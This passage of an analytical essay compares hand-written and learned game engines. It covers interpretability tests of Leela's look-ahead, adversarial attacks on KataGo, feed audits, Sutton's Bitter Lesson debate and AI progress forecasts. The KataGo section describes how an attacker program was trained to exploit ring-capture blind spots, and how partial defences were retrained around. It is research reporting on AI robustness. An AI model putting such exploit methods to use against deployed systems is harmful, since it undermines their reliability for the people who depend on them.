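This is weak evidence about how much the players learned. If the puzzles were spread evenly over the three stages, each score comes from only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the smallest gain could be a single extra correct answer. In addition, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may partly have learned to predict AlphaZero. Still, the experiment suggests that strong players can pick up some of what a network has learned, as backgammon experts did when they adopted TD-Gammon's opening moves.

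The grandmasters also did not receive the concepts as definitions in words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) addresses that problem by using ideas such as passed pawns and restricted pieces to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. An engine's score shows which move it prefers but leaves out these ideas, even if the engine is hand-written.

### Testing whether a network uses a concept

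The main objection to probing is that a network may contain a concept without using it. A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a king is often safer after castling, so a probe for king safety might mostly detect castled kings. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from what accompanies it. A stronger test is to change the network's internal values and see whether its choice of move changes. Schut and colleagues ran this kind of test by strengthening their concepts inside AlphaZero's network.

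In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used such interventions to test whether Leela's network looks ahead. They studied the network alone, with the tree search switched off. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of values for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter the values for one square at a time.

They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it has looked ahead, its values for h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. The test for each puzzle went as follows:

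1. Leela's network processes the puzzle, and the researchers record the probability it gives the correct move.
2. They change one detail of the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and run the network again. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's, so that a simple rule of thumb would be unlikely to notice them.
3. They return to the original puzzle but replace the values for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.
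4. They measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

In the tenth layer, replacing the values for the square of the player's *next* move, such as h4 in the example, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The altered square and the destination of the first move should matter anyway. Among the 61 squares other than these three, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only 37 percent.

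The researchers also found a connection, one number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention layers, that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A probe also correctly predicted the destination of the player's next move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

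These results are good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions and uses the result. Nobody programmed it to do this. It learned to predict what a tree search would choose, and seems to have learned part of the search as well. However, Jenner and colleagues deliberately selected difficult puzzles and followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and considers several lines. How it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

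### Correct moves that disappear before the output

Knowing that a network looks ahead is not enough to predict its next move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but the network finally chose a different one. Almost half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate.

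The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move over the one it chose. In 87 percent of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move. Later layers favoured safer moves, which is sensible in ordinary games.

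To test this explanation, the researchers altered the values in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Leela's tree search also finds these moves when it has enough time, so the full program is more reliable than its network alone.

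Training can also produce different habits by chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with different random starting points and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90 percent. The other two gave that move less than 8 percent and strongly favored a pawn move. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so a forecast of playing strength could be right for all four networks without predicting which move each would choose.

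### A weak opponent that beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public and trains mainly through self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker used a similar network and search, but it played all its training games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

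The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early when it was playing without search. After the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness.

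This attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to protect the ring, and the attacker captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With 10 million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

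The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the attacker would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. KataGo's rating accurately summarizes its results against ordinary opponents, but it did not predict the losses to this attacker.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. He then played without help from a computer and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other Go programs.

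### Why the defences only partly worked

After learning of the attack, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a version trained further won 47 percent of its games against the May 2023 network, which used 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local method that fails on large rings.

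The table shows the results after the researchers trained a new attacker against each program. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with added ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
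| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one new attacker won 81 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Resisting an attack that KataGo had trained against also took little computation, far less than finding the next attack. But none of the defences stopped newly trained attackers, and most of the reliable attacks still used rings. To a person, the new rings differ little from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea behind them.

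One new attack, which did not involve a ring, led KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from taking its compensation. This attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations. The network made this mistake even though one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The transformer's failure suggests the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only opponents with its own strengths and blind spots may never be punished for its mistakes. Tesauro had warned of a similar problem in the 1990s. Tseng's team suggests training against a varied population of opponents, or against many more kinds of attack, but did not test either. The newest KataGo network in their study dates from May 2024, and later ones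 may be more resistant.

KataGo's developers have also used hand-picked positions to fix a weakness in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games, reports that the weakness seems to have reappeared in the transformer program, which trained without those positions. In these cases, people supplied training examples that self-play had not produced.

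Self-play has also produced fragile programs in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an adversary that can remove some of a program's legal moves, mostly in simplified versions of poker. Carefully chosen removals did more harm than random ones, and in one family of games the gap widened as the games grew more complex. Further training did not restore the programs' play. Ordinary opponents cannot remove legal moves, so this result is weaker evidence about normal play than the attacks on KataGo are.

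### Blind spots in hand-written engines

Opponents exploited hand-written programs too, as Kasparov did in his first match against Deep Blue. Blocked positions were a well-known problem. When pawns lock the board, neither side may be able to make progress, but a formula that adds up material and mobility can still show a large advantage. In a fast online game in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura locked the position against Rybka, then one of the strongest engines. Rybka's evaluation favoured its own side, so it made damaging concessions to avoid a draw under the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and Nakamura eventually won. Like KataGo with its rings, Rybka gave a confident evaluation of a position that a person could see was unusual.

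More search did not solve the problem, because the danger or deadlock could lie beyond what the engine could search. Learned evaluation has not eliminated it either. In a 2024 game against Stockfish, Leela drew an otherwise lost position by building a fortress. Stockfish, which by then used a neural evaluation, evaluated its position as more than five pawns ahead for over 100 moves.

A readable evaluation can also mislead people who ignore the search. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish 8's score. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's estimate was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula left out the capture because the program's search would account for it. Someone who read only the formula would conclude that the program had failed to detect the capture.

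In practice, the two kinds of system differ mainly in how people repair them. Deep Blue's team could change a faulty term and know exactly what the new rule was. KataGo's developers understood the ring attack well and could add examples of it to the training, but they had to play more games to find out what the network had learned from those examples.

### Audits of what a feed shows people

X has not released the full model behind its feed, so outsiders cannot probe it. But they can audit the feed by comparing what it shows real users with what a simple rule would have shown them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In early 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for about 800 American users, along with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The users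 then answered questions about both sets.

Sixty-two percent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological set. Forty-six percent showed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38 percent in the chronological set. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political ones. A company would miss this side effect if its live-traffic tests measured only clicks, replies and time spent.

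The comparison covers what people saw, but not how it affected them. For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists and that users kept following them after it was turned off, which likely explains the difference.

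Reading the code would not have revealed this asymmetry, because it depended on how people changed their own accounts in response to the feed. The result fits Wiedemann's expectation that a feed trained on reactions would favour right-wing accounts, but does not show that this training caused it. Both studies examined the 2023 system, so the effects of the transformer that X now uses could differ in size or kind.

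## The historical argument and the record of forecasts

The best-known claim about the shift from expert-written to learned systems is based on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of modern reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. According to Sutton, researchers repeatedly build their knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

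Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computing. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the gain over a three-year project is less than threefold, so a researcher who wants results by the end has good reason to add expert knowledge. Over 20 years the gain is about a thousandfold, which few hand-written rules can match. Hand-written programs also run on the faster computers, but Sutton argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using the extra power.

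### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports the argument with four cases. In chess, he credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In Go, he says, decades of effort to use human knowledge to avoid search proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined large-scale search with self-play.

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded competing speech recognition systems that had to understand sentences drawn from about 1,000 words. Sutton describes this contest as a win for statistical methods over methods based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which met DARPA's goal in 1976, was more of a mixture. It combined hand-written pronunciations and grammar in one large network and searched it for the best match. Hidden Markov models, which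 estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another, became the main approach in the 1980s. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network to score the sounds and cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent.

In computer vision, engineers used to write formulas for useful features. One such formula, SIFT, summarised the directions in which brightness changes around a point in an image. At the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best entry based on hand-designed features missed the right category for 26.2 percent of photographs. AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, missed it for 15.3 percent.

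### What people still had to design

Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had moved their effort to designing the network, assembling and labeling the training data, and choosing how to train. Convolution itself builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks also gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign because it lacked knowledge that people have. He argued that people would not make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red.

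In 2020, Google researchers tested the value of convolution with the vision transformer, which leaves most of it out. The transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. Brooks was right that the built-in assumption greatly reduced the data needed, though enough data could make up for its absence, as Sutton argued. But collecting 300 million images and training on them took work and money, and Brooks's main demand was that researchers count such expenses.

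He also pointed out that progress in chips was slowing and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. AI companies have since got much of their extra computing power by spending more. Econlib noted in 2026 that private investment in AI in the United States could exceed $100 billion a year. Falling prices, the cause Sutton named, explain only part of the growth in computing power, and spending cannot rise at that pace indefinitely.

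Even after Brooks's reply, old and new kinds of human effort differ in how widely they can be used. Deep Blue's table for rooks was useful only in chess, whereas the residual network that strengthened AlphaGo Zero came from image recognition. A general design takes ingenuity too, but people can use it in many fields. Sutton's argument is about knowledge of a particular subject, so the continued need for engineers does not refute it.

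Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objected to the chess case itself. He considers Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge, and guessed that a program built in 1997 using AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

A rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, during which 5,000 chips generated its games. Each chip could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in mid-1997 could perform about one trillion, so it would have needed roughly 200 years to do the same number. The chips rarely ran at full speed, but even if they had averaged a tenth of it, the supercomputer would have needed about 20 years. Relying on expert knowledge was therefore a sensible choice for IBM, even though learning later replaced it.

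### How Sutton chose his cases

Sutton's four cases show that his lesson can hold, but not how often it does, because he picked prominent examples of it. The cases are also related, since chess and Go programs share methods, and speech and vision both changed when the same kind of neural network became practical. Even four randomly chosen cases that all fit the lesson would be only modest evidence. If it held in 47 percent of fields, four random fields would all fit about one time in twenty, so the usual 95 percent standard would rule out only shares below 47 percent.

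Nielsen lists cases that Sutton left out. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. He says mathematical insight has contributed far more than faster computers to factoring large numbers. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who reported that some problems in particle physics were nearly hopeless for standard deep learning until researchers built in the symmetries of the equations. Nielsen argues that excluding calculators because they are not AI defines AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly.

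Case and Danger offer a more recent counter-case in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They wrote a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, and they report that the combination beat either part alone. They do not want the field to abandon neural networks. Their program also relies heavily on search, which Sutton counts as a general method, so it partly supports his argument too.

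This flexibility makes the lesson hard to test. Sutton could count Stockfish's hand-written search as a success for search, or say that learning will later replace its rules. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or 100. A company choosing a design for the next five years needs to know which.

The claim that built-in knowledge leads to a plateau is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. Samuel's checkers program did stop improving because its features were inadequate. Stockfish, however, gained 150 Elo points in the two years before its developers adopted a neural network, so the engine was still improving when a better method replaced its hand-written evaluation.

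### Whether language models fit the lesson

Many AI developers cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton disagrees. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he says that these models use massive computation but also build in large amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the essay's lesson. His deeper objection is that a model trained to predict text has no goal in the world, and so no way to determine whether its output was right.

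In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Sutton place this expectation in a history of AI. In the first period they describe, programs such as AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge, but only in simulations with a clear reward. Language models then learned a much wider range of tasks from human text, but were less able to discover knowledge of their own. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to combine this breadth with the ability to discover, by acting in the real world over months or years and learning from the results.

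Silver and Sutton's main argument is about which rewards a system should learn from. If an expert judges a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the system cannot earn a reward for a recipe that is better than the expert realises, but it can if someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. They call the second kind of reward grounded, and suggest using measurements such as heart rate, exam results, profit and likes. They also propose a network that combines these signals to suit each user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

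Recommenders have learned from likes and viewing time for years, but engineers still have to decide which measurements represent success. User feedback may help with that decision, though Silver and Sutton only sketch how this would work.

Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in European history, at a valuation of $5 billion. The company aims to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, through reinforcement learning. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, the company will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

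The funding shows what investors hope for, and one investor, Sequoia Capital, overstates the evidence. Its *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits the removal of human games with raising AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, was rated only about 330 points below the final AlphaGo Zero, so most of that gain must have come from other changes.

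Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants a system that learns continually on about 20 watts. Brooks gave the same figure for the brain, so the two critics of today's systems now have similar aims on energy. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence and rejects training on artificial data. He argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning.

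#### The case for starting from human text

Researchers who build on language models mostly agree with Sutton that learning from experience will matter more, but they disagree with him about where it should begin. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, made their case that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton accepted that nothing in principle prevents this. But in practice, he said, people who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and others with more scalable methods overtake them.

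Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, disputes Sutton's comparison with animals because evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's brain, and developers have no practical way to rerun evolution. In a reply to Sutton that MarketNews reposted, he calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", which gives models a starting point for reinforcement learning. Willison quotes him describing the resulting models as "ghosts" that imitate people, and saying that developers could make them more like animals over time.

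According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy believes that animals use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills. Thezvi doubts this and thinks people also use it for intellectual tasks. Karpathy also said in the interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the intellectual work people do, was still a decade away.

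Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more confident. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expects AGI around 2030 and increasingly believes the industry has found the right technical path. His colleague Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, lists both scaling and new technological paradigms as routes from AGI to superintelligence, so even within the company, current methods are not treated as the only way forward.

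So far the record favours starting from human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the general-purpose models that have since solved famous open problems in mathematics all learned from human text first. Silver and Sutton wrote that imitation alone probably could not produce such results, and these models don't contradict that claim because they were also trained with reinforcement learning. The bolder claim, that a system would do better without human text, has little support outside games. The closest attempt, by Cowsik and colleagues, is still a proof of concept.

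Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

### Three views of how quickly capabilities grow

AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument about whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, a process nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected a slower process spread over many organisations.

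In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero's simple design had quickly surpassed everything people had learned about Go, which fitted his low opinion of "our accumulated skills". He also noted that one laboratory had pulled far ahead, although Hanson's view implied that it should have needed many components from many companies. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years without rewriting their own code, so Yudkowsky reasoned that very fast progress did not even require self-improvement.

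Hanson replied that innovations vary in size, and that most of the value in any field comes from many small ones. He therefore found a large advance in one game unsurprising, and argued that only a large advance in broad ability would support Yudkowsky's view. He thought the best evidence about whether broad intelligence needs many parts would come from broadly intelligent systems, such as the human brain. A program that does one thing with one main tool could provide little evidence either way.

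Language models have since become much broader systems, and their development partly supports each man's view. Their basic design is fairly simple, and in 2021 Yudkowsky said that progress had needed even less complexity than he had expected. He said this made it more plausible that AI could spend some time at an advanced level before becoming superintelligent. But the models also learn from an enormous amount of human text. In 2008 Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, because he believed that what a mind knows matters more than how it is built. He was wrong about the method, but the models' need for so much text fits his view of knowledge.

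Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory has held up less well. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a reconstruction of DeepMind's method, after the program had won all 14 of its games against top Korean professionals. But DeepMind had published a detailed description of the method, so Go does not show how long a company could keep its lead if it kept its method secret.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects steadier progress. He reasons that before anyone builds a system that does something valuable very well, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse, and that competition removes easy gains wherever a lot of money is at stake. Few people worked on Go before DeepMind did, so he does not see a jump there as a problem for his view. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within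 a single year. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. Christiano therefore expects rapid change too, but with years of visible acceleration beforehand.

### Checking forecasts for Go

Since at least the 1990s, people had been predicting when a computer would beat the best Go players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

| Forecaster | Year | Expected wait |
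|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | 100 years, perhaps longer |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, of the Deep Blue team | 2007 | Less than 10 years, using brute-force search |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Perhaps 10 years |

Coulom, who knew the programs well, was wrong by about eight years, though he said he disliked making predictions. Hsu got the date right but not the method, since AlphaGo depended on learned networks and a different kind of search. So a correct date can be poor evidence that the forecaster understood how progress would happen. Before they learned of the Fan Hui match, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a Go program a 30 percent chance of beating a top professional. Afterwards they gave it about 90 percent, so most of the surprise came from that first match rather than from Lee Sedol's defeat.

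Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a better forecast than Coulom's. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of the head start a weaker player needs for an even game. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a head start of four stones. At one stone a year, programs would have needed no head start by 2017.

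But someone using only the latest matches could have reached the opposite conclusion. Programs beat a different professional in 2012, 2013 and 2014, each time with a four-stone handicap, which suggests no progress. Three games against three opponents are far too few to set aside a 30-year trend, but a forecaster has to choose which data to extrapolate before knowing which will give the right forecast.

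Grace's trend also helps measure the jump. In its 2015 tests, DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 Elo and AlphaGo at 3,140. DeepMind equated 230 Elo points with about one amateur rank, or one stone, so AlphaGo was about five stones ahead, which is five years of progress at the old rate of about one stone a year. Part of this lead came from hardware, because this version of AlphaGo ran on many machines. The same calculation for the 2017 AlphaGo Zero gives 14 years of progress in about two. That figure is probably too high, because a stone is worth more Elo points among stronger players, but it supports Yudkowsky better than the first match alone does.

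### Looking for jumps in other technologies

Grace's study also covered chess, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and several kinds of machine learning. Progress was mostly smooth over periods of years, and the gains from better algorithms were about 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. These findings agree with Hanson and Christiano. However, the data ended before AlphaGo, and Grace noted that she had noticed some of the examples because they had improved so much.

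Her organisation, AI Impacts, later searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It measured each jump by the number of years the previous trend would have taken to advance as far. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 50 at once, the jump was equal to 25 years of progress. AI Impacts examined nearly 40 trends and by 2020 had found ten events that clearly represented more than a century of progress. Nuclear weapons, for example, released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

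Famous advances in AI look smaller by this measure. AI Impacts found no jump in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 that equaled ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years. The winning error rate at the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2 to 25.8 percent. AlexNet then cut it by 10.5 points, or a little over four years of progress at that rate. But that rate is based on a single interval between two contests. If the earlier improvement had been 1 point, the same result would count as a jump of more than ten years.

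The ten large jumps show that technologies sometimes advance suddenly. They can't be used to estimate the odds of a jump in AI, because AI Impacts mostly looked at cases where somebody already suspected a jump. Choosing the measure afterwards creates a similar problem. Suppose an invention affects ten independent measures, and each has a 10 percent chance of showing a jump by accident. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent. People who prefer smooth trends can also choose a measure afterwards. *AlphaGo*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes the complaint that anyone can dismiss AlphaGo by drawing a trend line through earlier programs once the result is known.

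Forecasts recorded in advance avoid this problem, but a few of them provide little evidence. In 2021 and early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky at least 16, so both thought it unlikely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is weak support for a whole theory of progress, because it comes from a single question.

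### The count of solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides a larger test. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their combined answers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, within 27 years. On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

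The survey's forecast of an even chance within 27 years allows some chance within three, so one early success would not prove it wrong. But many other successes came with it. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was lower than 32, or less than one a year. By AI Impacts' method, the six months therefore equalled at least 34 years of earlier progress, compared with about five years for AlphaGo's first jump.

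djbinder used a rule to set the list, so the count does not depend on picking the most impressive successes, though the exact share still depends on the list. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October alone covered 90 of 500 top problems in a ranking made by AI models. It also gives the number of attempts, which lists of famous results usually omit. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 major open problems and produced results for 372, or 9 percent. About 63 percent of those results were full solutions, and another 27 percent settled special cases.

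The model also did not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general result. Counterexamples made up 21 percent of OpenAI's results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI solutions and a quarter of human solutions from the previous decade.

Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Such reactions are weaker evidence than the survey, because people volunteered them afterwards and those who had expected the results may have had less reason to write. But they are consistent with the survey, and they come from people who knew how hard the problems were.

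The sudden rise in the count does not show that the models' ability rose as suddenly. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems within their reach, so the famous open ones lie beyond it. Suppose people can solve problems up to a difficulty of 100, and an AI improves steadily from 80 to 90, 100 and 110. It solves no open problems in the first three stages, but in the fourth it can solve every open problem between 100 and 110. A forecaster who watched only the count would have had no warning, but one who also tracked contest scores would have seen the AI approaching the human limit. Even so, the models went from gold medals in a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, which is fast on any reasonable scale.

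This case is much better evidence than Go in the dispute over growth. The models were general-purpose and the problems came from most areas of mathematics, so Hanson's objection that one game is little evidence is weaker here. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic produced major results within weeks of each other, which does not fit the idea of one laboratory far ahead of everyone. Christiano's prediction about the economy remains untested. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, though he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas.

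The count is also a poor guide to future progress. At most 68 problems remain on djbinder's list, so at 32 every six months they would run out in little more than a year, and the pace would then have to fall. The remaining problems may also be harder, in which case the pace will fall sooner, even if the models keep improving.
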